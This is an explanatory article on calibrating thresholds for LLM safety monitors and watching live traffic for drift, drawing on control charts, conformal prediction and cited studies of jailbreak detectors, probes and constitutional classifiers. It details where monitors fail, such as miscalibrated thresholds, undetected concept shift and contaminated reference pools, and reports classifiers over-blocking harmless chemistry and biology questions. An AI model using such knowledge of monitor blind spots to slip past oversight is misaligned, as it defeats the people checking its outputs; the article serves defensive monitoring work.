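# Calibrating LLM monitors on reference data and then monitoring live outputs

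## What is done before deployment and what is done after

A monitor for a large language model (LLM) is a program that scores how likely each of the model's outputs, conversations or agent runs is to be harmful or wrong. It may be a small text classifier, a second LLM with a written policy, or a probe that reads the first model's internal activations. Before any live outputs exist, someone has to choose a threshold, the score beyond which the monitor flags an output for action. The usual method is to collect a set of outputs, called the reference data, and pick the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on them. The operator then applies that threshold to live traffic, which may not resemble the reference data.

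Suppose an assistant holds 100,000 conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless. Its monitor scores each conversation from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The operator accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, so one harmless conversation in a hundred may be flagged. That is about 1,000 false flags a day. If ten conversations that day are harmful and the monitor catches them all, reviewers must open about 1,010 conversations to find those ten.

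### The pipeline in order

Steps 1 to 4 make up the reference phase, and the live phase begins at step 5.

1. **Collect.** The operator gathers reference data, say 10,000 conversations that reviewers have judged harmless.
2. **Score.** The monitor scores all 10,000, in the same version and with the same settings that it will have in service.
3. **Compute a threshold.** The operator finds the score that only 100 of the 10,000 exceed, give or take a small correction for sample size. Suppose it is 0.83.
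4. **Freeze.** The threshold and the reference scores now stay as they are.
5. **Score live outputs.** Every new conversation gets a score.
6. **Flag.** A conversation that scores above 0.83 goes to whatever follow-up the operator has arranged.
7. **Test for change.** At intervals the operator compares the live scores as a body with the reference scores, and raises a drift alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.
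8. **Recalibrate.** If the traffic has changed for good, the operator collects new reference data and computes the threshold again.

Published monitors follow this outline closely. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set one threshold from held-out labelled data, assuming that deployment data come from the same distribution. An alarm can then halt the model's answer, pass it to a stronger checker or call in a human reviewer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, was even closer to the running example. He set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then kept the thresholds fixed. His monitors judged users' requests rather than the model's answers. His results held when he recomputed the thresholds from a second harmless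 pool, from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. If a threshold isn't recomputed when the traffic changes, the share of harmless conversations it flags can change. For example, the assistant's harmless conversations might come to score somewhat higher than the reference data, so that 2% of them exceeded 0.83. At that realised rate, the rate the threshold gives on live traffic, reviewers would face 2,000 false flags a day instead of 1,000, even though the arithmetic in step 3 was correct.

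Steps 6 and 7 address different questions, which Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, phrases as "Is this answer good?" and "Has the system's behavior changed?" A flag concerns one conversation, while a drift alarm concerns the whole stream, and either can occur without the other. One user who asks for help with a poisoning should trigger a flag, but that conversation barely changes the distribution of 100,000 scores. A wave of new users who write in Portuguese may shift thousands of harmless scores from 0.1 to 0.3, which changes the distribution even though none of those conversations crosses the 0.83 threshold. Xie's list of responses to a drift alarm includes recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature, most of which would be excessive for a single bad answer.

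Without step 7, a monitor can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, and that in production those labels usually arrive days or weeks late, if at all.

### Control charts

The two-phase design comes from factory quality control. In the early 1920s, engineers in the Bell telephone system wanted fewer failures in amplifiers and other equipment buried underground. In May 1924, one of them, Walter Shewhart, sent his superior a short memo with a sketch of what is now the control chart.

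Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that always act on a process and together produce a stable spread of results. A special cause, such as a worn part, comes from outside that stable system. In a monitoring pipeline, it could be a software fault that sends the monitor empty text. To tell the two apart, a control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the mean of a stable period and limits three standard deviations to either side. Operators look for a special cause only when a point falls outside the limits.

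The assistant's daily flag count can be plotted on a control chart. If it has 100,000 independent conversations a day, each with exactly a 1% chance of a flag, the count would average 1,000 with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. Limits set three standard deviations from the average would be about 906 and 1,094, so a day with 1,050 flags would be unremarkable, but one with 1,300 would be well outside the limits. Real limits need to be wider because a threshold computed from 10,000 reference conversations only fixes the true flag rate to between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The daily average could therefore be anywhere from 800 to 1,200 before the traffic has changed. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) warn that a chart needs an impractically large baseline sample to perform as if the true values were known.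 They also warn that correlation between successive points produces many misleading signals, and one user who opens forty conversations in a day can introduce such correlation.

Quality engineers call the study of the stable period Phase I and the monitoring of later production Phase II. The names seem to date from a 1976 paper, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. Shewhart himself focused mostly on Phase I. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a Phase 0 for deciding what to measure and collecting it, and a Phase III for maintenance. The four phases roughly match the eight steps above. *An overview of phase I analysis for process improvement and monitoring* (2014) found that the vast majority of research dealt with Phase II, and that most Phase II methods assumed an accurate baseline.

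Even a process that has not changed will cross its control limits now and then. If the points are independent and normally distributed, and the limits are set three standard deviations from the mean, each point has a 0.27% chance of causing a false alarm. The average number of points until a false alarm, called the in-control average run length, is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370. A chart with one point a day gives a false alarm about once a year, and an operator who keeps twenty such charts, one for each of twenty languages, gets one every two or three weeks. After a real change the run length should be short, but it depends on the size of the change. A shift of three standard deviations takes two points on average to detect, while a shift of one standard deviation takes about 44. Cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations over time, detect the smaller shifts sooner.

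The average run length of 370 depends on the data being normally distributed. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality, on which Shewhart relied, guarantees only that no more than one point in nine falls outside the limits. Monitor scores are far from normal when most of them are near 0, and Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting limits for such data at percentiles of the distribution. The monitor's threshold is a percentile limit, with an average run length of 100 harmless conversations. Reviewers can tolerate that rate for flags, but a drift alarm with the same average run length, tested at every conversation, would sound 1,000 times a day.

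### Why the reference stays frozen

A threshold that follows live traffic can hide a rise in harmful conversations. Suppose the operator recomputed it every night to flag the top 1% of the past month's scores. The monitor would then flag about 1,000 conversations a day, however many were harmful. If harmful conversations grew over a year from 10 a day to 3,000, the number of flags would hardly change, and about 2,000 harmful conversations would get through each day.

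*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) analyses charts whose limits come from a moving window of the latest *w* points. It proves that if the observations are independent and their level shifts permanently, the chart is more likely than usual to raise an alarm only during the next *w* points. After that, the window contains only post-change data, so the new level has become the baseline. A slow drift can be even harder to detect, because the change may stay small within every window. Leong's system therefore collects its reference scores before monitoring starts and re-estimates nothing afterwards, a rule he considers critical to the validity of the later tests.

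By 1920, Bell engineers had noticed that continual adjustment in response to defects made the variation worse, which is an older reason not to keep recomputing the threshold. W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the effect by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, summarizes Deming's lesson that correcting for chance results adds variation. Suppose each drop has an independent random error *e*. If the operator moves the funnel after every drop by the opposite of the last miss, the next marble misses by its own error minus the previous one, and the variance of that difference is twice that of *e*. A threshold recomputed each day from 500 freshly reviewed harmless conversations would behave in a similar way. Only five of the 500 lie above it, so chance variation in those five would swing the assistant's false flags between roughly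 300 and 2,000 a day with no change in the traffic.

Deming's lesson holds for a process that is already stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the conditions in which adjustment does harm are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. Chat traffic drifts more than a fixed funnel does, so his objection carries some weight here and is the argument for adjusting thresholds automatically.

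A frozen baseline can cause false alarms when the traffic changes for legitimate reasons. Helm and colleagues simulated LLM agents that kept learning from one another. Limits fixed on an early stretch of the simulation produced repeated alarms as the group developed normally, while limits from a moving window mostly did not. In Leong's tests, the rate of false drift alarms rose 5.4-fold under mixed production traffic unless he recalibrated on representative traffic. The compromise in quality control is to keep the baseline fixed between deliberate reviews. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether the Phase I model still fits, with a rise in false alarms as one possible trigger for a check. They would leave the limits alone if the difference is too small to matter in practice.

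### What has to stay the same

Applying an error rate from the reference data to live traffic requires assuming that the two are exchangeable. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines variables as exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering. For a monitor, this means that if the reference and live conversations were shuffled together, nothing about a conversation would indicate which set it came from. The score of a new harmless conversation is then equally likely to take any rank among the harmless reference scores, so its chance of landing in the top 1% is about 1%. Conformal calibration sets thresholds from these ranks and needs no assumption beyond exchangeability.

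Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. If you pick one of two biased coins at random and toss it repeatedly, the tosses are exchangeable, yet the early ones help predict later ones because they are evidence of which coin you hold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general rule that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. An operator therefore doesn't need to know which kind of traffic the system is getting, provided that the reference and live data share it. But Xie finds exchangeability difficult to justify for deployed LLMs, since users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops and developers update the model.

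The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so the scores need not be probabilities. If a programmer squared every score, the threshold would go from 0.83 to about 0.69 and the monitor would flag the same conversations. Squaring would matter a great deal for a second meaning of "calibration" in machine learning. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines a classifier as confidence-calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it gets 70% of the cases right when it gives 70% confidence. A monitor can have a sound 1% threshold even if most of the conversations it scores at 0.9 are harmless, and its false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 can be unknown even if its probabilities are accurate.

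*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of an overconfident score that reads 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. The conformal procedure compensates with a more extreme threshold, such as 0.95, and the error bound still holds, but an extreme threshold is more sensitive to noise in a finite sample. In the paper's experiments, correcting the probabilities cut their average error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs that the system could route by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the score ranked the inputs mattered far more than this correction.

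A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of reference and live data. Researchers classify shifts by what changes, and the consequences for a fixed threshold vary widely between types.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct verdict on each input stays the same. For example, medical students might start using the assistant before their exams and ask about fatal doses. The monitor would give these harmless conversations high scores, so the false alarm rate would rise. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists unfamiliar vocabulary, style and structure as the usual sources of difficulty for LLMs.

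*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a label shift as a change in how common each class is, with the appearance of each class unchanged. For example, harmful conversations might rise from 10 a day to 200 after a news event, while the monitor still detects 60% of them. The false alarm rate stays at 1% because the threshold was set using only harmless conversations. But a flag is now more likely to be correct, since the number of real cases rises from 6 in about 1,006 flags to 120 in about 1,120.

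In a concept shift, the correct verdict for the same text changes. For example, an everyday word becomes the street name of a drug, and conversations that score 0.2, which used to be reliably harmless, now include drug sales. The scores may not change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on prediction models for tabular data, tested whether a detector that sees only inputs can notice such a shift. Swapping the test labels without changing the inputs ruined the model's accuracy, but the detector raised no more alarms than it did with no shift. Changing the mix of classes barely affected accuracy, but the detector caught it wherever the inputs changed substantially. For the assistant, step 7 can therefore pass a stream on which the monitor has stopped working, and the operator will find out only if people read and label some of the conversations.

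## Collecting the reference data

A 1% threshold flags 1% of whatever population the reference data came from, so the assistant's operator has to decide where to get its 10,000 harmless conversations. The usual sources are prompts written or selected for research, public logs of other people's chats, the operator's own logs, and live traffic that the new monitor scores before it is allowed to act. Research prompts and public logs are easy to get and available before launch. Using the operator's own traffic takes more time and intrudes more on users' privacy, but that traffic is much closer to what the monitor will score once it is live.

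### Where harmless conversations come from

Curated sets are the easiest to obtain. Dolly is a public collection of instructions that employees of the software company Databricks wrote for training chatbots. Almost nothing in it is harmful, so reviewers have little to do. But people who write examples for a dataset tend to write short, complete requests on one subject, while users of a real assistant paste in part of a contract, swear at it or ask how many pills they can safely take. OR-Bench, another curated set, differs from ordinary use in the opposite direction, because its prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A threshold that flagged 1% of OR-Bench would probably flag far less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

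Public chat logs contain messages that real people typed. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from visitors to a website that hosts many chatbots, and ToxicChat comes from users of an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna. None of these people were using the operator's product, and the logged answers come from other developers' models. If the monitor scores answers, the operator has to give the logged prompts to its own assistant and score the replies. This works properly only for the first turn, because a user's second message responds to an answer that the operator's assistant never gave.

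The operator's own logs have the same user population and system prompt as the live traffic, and usually the same model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) used chat and coding traffic from Google's products, with personal information removed, to limit false alarms in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Removing this information can change a score, because the live message contains a name where the stored copy has a placeholder. It is safer to score the original text, save the score, and then remove personal information from the stored copy.

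In silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the monitor scores every conversation in the live system, but nobody acts on the scores. The reference data then pass through the same software as later traffic, including any bug that cuts long messages short. One week of silent running gives the assistant's operator 700,000 scores from which to draw 10,000. During that week, about 70 harmful conversations take place without the new monitor's protection. An operator can reduce the harm by leaving older safeguards on, or by acting from the first day on only the most extreme scores.

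Once the monitor starts blocking requests, users rephrase them or leave, which silent running can't reproduce. Blocking can also bias the logs. If the system doesn't record scores for blocked conversations, the harmless ones that scored above 0.83 will be missing. An operator who computed a new 1% threshold from the remaining scores would then flag about 2% of harmless traffic, which is the 1% already missing plus 1% of the rest. The system therefore has to log every score, including those of blocked conversations.

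### Curated prompts and real users

How far off can a curated set be? Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers word so as to get past a model's safety training. Four of the detectors read internal signals of the model they protect, and the fifth looks only at the text. For each of four open chat models, the researchers set every detector's threshold at the score that 5% of 200 Dolly prompts exceeded. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. These are the shares that the detectors flagged:

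| Detector | What it uses | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | nearness to stored harmless and harmful examples | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | a weighted sum of activations | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | similarity of gradients to stored examples | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | hidden states | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
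| Windowed perplexity | how improbable the text is | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false alarm rates were 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. If the assistant's 1% threshold were off by the same factors, reviewers would open 2,300 to 5,400 harmless conversations a day instead of 1,000. 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5% of harmless WildChat prompts. The exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, flagged 1.6%, but it caught only 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold.

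Some of this could be luck, since only ten of 200 prompts lie above a 5% threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore calculated that, if Dolly and ToxicChat were exchangeable, chance could raise the realised rate to about 9%, at 95% confidence. Of the 20 rates in the table, 16 are above that limit, and most remained above it after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also set MTK's threshold on subsets of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly set, and MTK then raised fewer false alarms than it had with the Dolly threshold. The source of the prompts was therefore responsible, and a larger Dolly sample would not have helped. A few disguised attacks did not explain the WildChat result either, since removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little. That check is limited because an automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts harmless.

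The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because both rely on a bank of 800 harmless examples, 300 of which come from Dolly. The researchers kept these 300 out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still resemble them and so score as unusually harmless. The bank can't be the whole explanation, since windowed perplexity doesn't use one and still flagged at least 12.2% of ToxicChat on every model.

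A threshold that is too low also makes a detector seem better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attack prompts across twelve kinds of attack when its threshold was set on Dolly, but only 57.0% when it was set on ToxicChat. If a developer advertised a 96.5% detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, the false alarm rate would describe prompts like Dolly's, which few users send.

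### Two pools that both look reasonable

Real users' prompts make a better reference, but groups of users can differ a lot. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though never exactly. Karne measured a larger gap between WildChat and a pool he built from LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same filters. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the LMSYS pool, while thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS pool flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

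For the assistant, errors of that size would mean anything from 200 to 3,600 false flags a day. A threshold high enough to give only 200 would also let more harmful requests through. Karne's pools differed in at least two ways. About 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained placeholders for personal details. His figures don't separate the effects of these differences. Both pools also contained only first messages of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they can't show how the monitors treat a long document or the tenth reply in a conversation.

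Two pools can also differ in difficulty. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) showed this in *SCOPE* with LLM judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. Their method accepts a judge's verdict if a measure of the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold, and discards it otherwise. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of accepted verdicts should disagree with human preferences. To test whether the threshold transfers, they calibrated it on one of three benchmarks and applied it to another. The ranges below cover four judges, and each figure is an average over 500 random splits of the data.

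| Calibrated on | Errors on MT-Bench | Errors on RewardBench | Errors on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 9.8–10.0% | 3.5–5.3% | 7.9–9.9% |
| RewardBench | 15.7–19.3% | 9.8–9.9% | 14.9–20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9.9–12.2% | 3.8–6.7% | 9.8–10.0% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks. The judge Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 12.0% of RewardBench pairs before any filtering, so the method could bring the error rate down to 10% by discarding about 2% of the verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, where the same judge was wrong 21.9% of the time, the RewardBench threshold again discarded about 2% of the verdicts, and 20.3% of the accepted ones were wrong. Calibrating on a harder benchmark kept the error rate well below 10% but needlessly discarded good verdicts. With a threshold from MT-Bench, this judge kept 67% of its RewardBench verdicts instead of 98%.

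Badshah and colleagues conclude, a little generously, that thresholds transfer between benchmarks of similar difficulty, such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. With thresholds from Chatbot Arena, three of the four judges exceeded 10% on MT-Bench, one by more than two percentage points. An operator who must borrow reference data can at least try two pools, as Karne did, and treat the gap between the results as a rough measure of how wrong the threshold may be.

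### Groups with a much higher false alarm rate

Setting thresholds on reference data controls only the average false alarm rate, even when the data match live traffic perfectly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic system that blocks information about chemical weapons, with one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. They searched for the pair of thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms: at most 0.5 percentage points extra on multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and 5 percentage points extra on OR-Bench. They then ran the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

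The classifiers flag chemistry questions more often than general traffic. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited grasp of technical material. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. GPQA questions are not typical traffic, so 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry give a closer estimate of what chemists experience. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general Claude.ai traffic.

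A small group of conversations can have a flag rate like GPQA's even when the overall rate is low. Suppose 500 of the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations are about advanced chemistry, and the monitor flags 26% of them, or 130, for review. If it also flags 870 of the other 99,500, the overall rate is exactly 1%. A random sample of 10,000 reference conversations would contain about 50 on advanced chemistry, with about 13 above the threshold. The operator would notice the high rate for chemistry only by counting flags for each topic.

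The operator can collect an extra sample from a small group to measure its rate more precisely, but should keep that sample out of the pool that sets the threshold. If the pool included 1,000 extra chemistry conversations, about 3.3% of it would score above 0.83. The operator would then raise the threshold until only 1% of the pool scored above it, and the monitor would flag well under 1% of live traffic.

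Some developers deliberately accept a higher false alarm rate for certain groups. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity 2. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, 6.7% of the harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless security discussions with several turns. The weights are defensible because such questions are rare and closely resemble attacks, but most of the inconvenience falls on computer security professionals.

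Anthropic has since published figures from live use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system by the share of production traffic that each refused in its first week after deployment. This share includes correct refusals, but it is close to the false alarm rate when harmful requests are rare. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a much lower refusal rate for the new design. The problem of specialist users persisted, however. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), states that Anthropic changed the biology safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model in August 2026. In Anthropic's own tests, 85% fewer biology questions triggered a fallback to downgraded handling after the change. This doesn't give a false alarm rate without the starting rate, but Anthropic was evidently content to have the model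 answer many of the questions that used to trigger the fallback. Requests for professional biology research and drug development remain restricted.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should be random, with every conversation in the monitored traffic equally likely to enter it. Reusing conversations that reviewers have already read would save work but bias the sample, since the monitor flagged most of them. The harmless ones among those flagged are all false alarms, with scores above 0.83. A threshold that flagged 1% of these false alarms would flag about 0.01% of harmless traffic, or about ten conversations a day.

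Labels from any search that favours hard cases have the same defect. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) reports it in a system that answers a yes-or-no question about each of 10,000 documents with as few calls to a large LLM as possible. The system first groups similar documents and has the LLM label a few from each group. If the labels in a group mostly agree, the whole group gets the majority answer. Otherwise, the system splits the group and labels more of it, so groups with mixed answers get more labels. If some groups remain unsettled, the system trains a small model on the labels and sets a threshold for trusting that model's answers.

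Kim and colleagues reuse the early labels for training but not for setting the threshold. Reusing them there would avoid labelling another 5% of the documents, but the early labels give a biased view of the remaining documents, so the statistical bound behind the threshold would no longer hold. The new sample isn't uniform either, because the system draws it separately from different ranges of the small model's score, but the threshold calculation corrects for this by weighting each range by the number of documents in it. A monitor's operator can likewise sample extra conversations that are in rare languages or have high scores, if each conversation's chance of selection is known and the threshold calculation corrects for it. This correction isn't possible for conversations that red-teamers or complaining users bring in, because their chance of selection is unknown.

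A random sample also has to come from a long enough period. A random sample from one Tuesday morning can miss the customers, languages and subjects of the weekend. If 1% of harmless weekday conversations score above 0.83 but 2% of weekend ones do, a threshold set from weekdays alone flags about 1.3% of harmless conversations over the whole week. The operator should sample from at least one full week, and longer if customers' use varies with school terms or monthly accounts. They should then check that every large customer and language appears in roughly its usual proportion.

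The reference data needs to cover long inputs, because a threshold chosen on short ones can cause many false alarms on long ones. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on harmless coding requests padded with software repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe's false alarm rate was 1.1% on short coding prompts and 82.1% on the long ones. Another's rose from 1.9% to 44.0%. Both probes score a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, so each additional token is another chance of a high score. If every token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The probe that the researchers selected averages over short stretches of text before taking a maximum, and its rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.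 Very long conversations may be too rare for a random sample to contain more than one or two, in which case the operator needs an extra sample of them, as with the chemists.

Before launch, the operator will want to check the threshold on conversations that weren't used to set it. Each user's conversations should all go in either the reference set or the check set. Suppose a crime novelist accounts for 40 of the 100 reference conversations above the threshold of 0.83. If her other conversations are in the check set, the share above the threshold there may be close to 1% only because she is in both sets, and the rate for new users could be different. Because a few heavy users can shift the threshold, 10,000 conversations from a few hundred people give a much less precise threshold than 10,000 from different people.

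The check set should also come from later dates than the data used to set the threshold, because the monitor will run only on traffic that arrives after the threshold is frozen. An operator might compute the threshold from three weeks of data and test it on the fourth. If the monitor flags 1.6% of harmless conversations in the fourth week, more than the threshold was set to allow, the traffic or its users are already changing. A random split of all four weeks would have hidden the change.

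Duplicates in the reference data can distort the threshold whether they are kept or removed. Suppose a customer's script sends the same harmless request thousands of times a day, making up 3% of traffic, and the request scores 0.9. The reference data would contain about 300 copies, so a threshold that flagged only 1% could not be below 0.9. If the script then stopped, the monitor would flag too little. But if the operator removed the copies and the script kept running, the monitor would flag all 3,000 of them every day, in addition to the expected 1,000. It is better to remove the script's requests from both the reference data and the monitored traffic, and to decide separately how to handle them. Copies that appear in both the threshold data and the check data should always be removed, because they make the two sets agree more than they otherwise would. Tehabsim and colleagues removed such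 overlaps as well as duplicates within each set.

Reference data must also be separate from the monitor's training data. A classifier usually gives lower scores to harmless examples it saw in training than to new ones, so a threshold set on training examples will be too low. Karne removed near matches with training text as well as exact ones, which is sensible because people copy and edit one another's prompts. The Dolly result suggests going further and avoiding any dataset that contributed to training, even if the specific examples are different. Sharma and colleagues paid contractors for harmless training data instead of using production conversations. They could then test the classifiers on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations that the classifiers had never seen. Conversations used to choose between two versions of the monitor also count as training data, because the chosen version may have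 won partly because it happened to do well on those conversations.

### Harmful conversations in the harmless pool

Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 reference conversations are harmful and have the 50 highest scores. The operator believes the whole pool is harmless and sets the threshold so that 100 conversations, or 1%, score above it. Only 50 of the 9,950 harmless conversations are among those 100, so the monitor flags about 0.5% of harmless traffic instead of the intended 1%. The threshold is too high, and the monitor misses harmful conversations that it would have caught at the intended setting.

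More generally, let α be the target rate, *c* the share of the pool that is harmful, and *d* the share of those harmful conversations that score above the threshold. The realised false alarm rate is then

(α − *cd*) / (1 − *c*).

With α = 1%, *c* = 0.5% and *d* = 100%, this gives 0.50%. If only 60% of the harmful conversations score above the threshold, it gives 0.70%. Contamination therefore affects a good monitor most, because a good monitor ranks the hidden harmful conversations at the top. If *c* reached 1% and every harmful conversation scored higher than every harmless one, the monitor would flag almost no harmless conversations, and it would miss nearly any harmful conversation milder than those in the pool.

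The problem is usually small on the operator's own traffic. If ten in 100,000 conversations are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average, and the realised rate is 0.99%. An operator with such traffic could compute a first threshold from unreviewed logs. Public chat logs are riskier because some of their users came to test what a chatbot would refuse. Logs from a week in which someone attacked the system with thousands of automated prompts are also riskier.

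Badshah and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect their judges by randomly flipping between 5% and 20% of the calibration labels. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed below 10%, but the share of verdicts accepted fell. For Qwen2.5-32B on MT-Bench, it fell from 51% to 23% with 5% of the labels wrong, and to zero with 20% wrong. The wrong labels made that system discard more verdicts, which is wasteful but safe. If harmful conversations get into a safety monitor's harmless pool, false alarms also stay below the target, but the monitor misses more harmful conversations.

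Removing too much from the pool causes the opposite error. People often drop everything that an automatic toxicity filter flags, but this also removes harmless conversations like the nurse's question about overdoses. If the filter removes the 50 highest-scoring harmless conversations, a threshold set to flag 1% of the rest will flag about 1.5% of live harmless traffic.

Human review avoids both errors, and it needn't cover all 10,000 conversations. Because the threshold depends on the size of the pool and the order of the scores near the top, reviewers can start from the highest score and read downwards, setting aside harmful conversations, until they have counted 100 harmless ones. The score of the 100th harmless conversation is the threshold, apart from the small correction for sample size. In the contaminated pool, reviewers would read about 150 conversations. These will include many of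 the hardest to judge, so two people should read each one independently. If reviewers mistook ten harmful conversations for harmless ones, the realised rate would fall by about 0.1 percentage points.

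## Setting a threshold for single outputs

Once the reference conversations have scores, finding the conformal threshold takes one sort and one count. Let *n* be the number of harmless reference conversations and α the target false alarm rate. The operator sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The monitor then flags every new conversation that scores above it.

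With 999 reference conversations and a 1% target, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, which leaves nine reference scores above the threshold. With the assistant's 10,000 conversations, the position is 9,901, which leaves 99 scores above the threshold of 0.83.

The formula contains *n* + 1 because the new conversation is ranked too. The extra 1 hardly matters with 10,000 conversations, but it does with 100. The plain 99th percentile of 100 scores is the second-highest score, and a new harmless conversation has a 2 in 101 chance of exceeding it, almost double the target. The conformal rule uses the highest score, which reduces the chance to 1 in 101.

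### Why the rule works

If the 999 reference conversations and one new harmless conversation are exchangeable, and no two have the same score, then every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking any given rank. It exceeds the threshold only if at least 990 reference scores lie below it, which means that its rank is 991 or higher. Ten ranks qualify, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%.

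The same argument works for any *n* and α. If *k* is the position from the formula, the chance of flagging a new harmless conversation is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). This chance is never above α and, without ties, is less than 1/(*n* + 1) below it. The proof doesn't depend on how good the monitor is. A monitor that gave every conversation a random number would also flag 1% of harmless conversations, and 1% of harmful ones.

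### False alarms that differ in cost

A count treats all false alarms alike, but a reviewer may clear one conversation in thirty seconds and need half an hour for the next. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal rule to losses of this kind. Let *L*ᵢ(λ) be the loss that reference conversation *i* causes when the threshold is λ. The loss must never exceed some maximum *B*, and it must never rise when the threshold rises. The operator takes the lowest λ for which

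(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new conversation is then at most α.

The operator doesn't know the new conversation's loss, so the calculation uses *B*, the largest possible loss, in its place. An operator who did know the loss could choose the lowest threshold at which the average of all *n* + 1 losses is at most α. Under exchangeability, the new conversation is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is this average, which is at most α. The real threshold is at least as high, because it assumes the worst possible loss. Since losses never rise with the threshold, the new conversation's expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

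For plain false alarms, the loss is 1 if the monitor flags the harmless conversation and 0 if it doesn't, so *B* is 1. With 999 reference conversations, the condition becomes (number above λ + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so at most nine scores can be above the threshold. The lowest threshold that satisfies this is the 990th score, as before.

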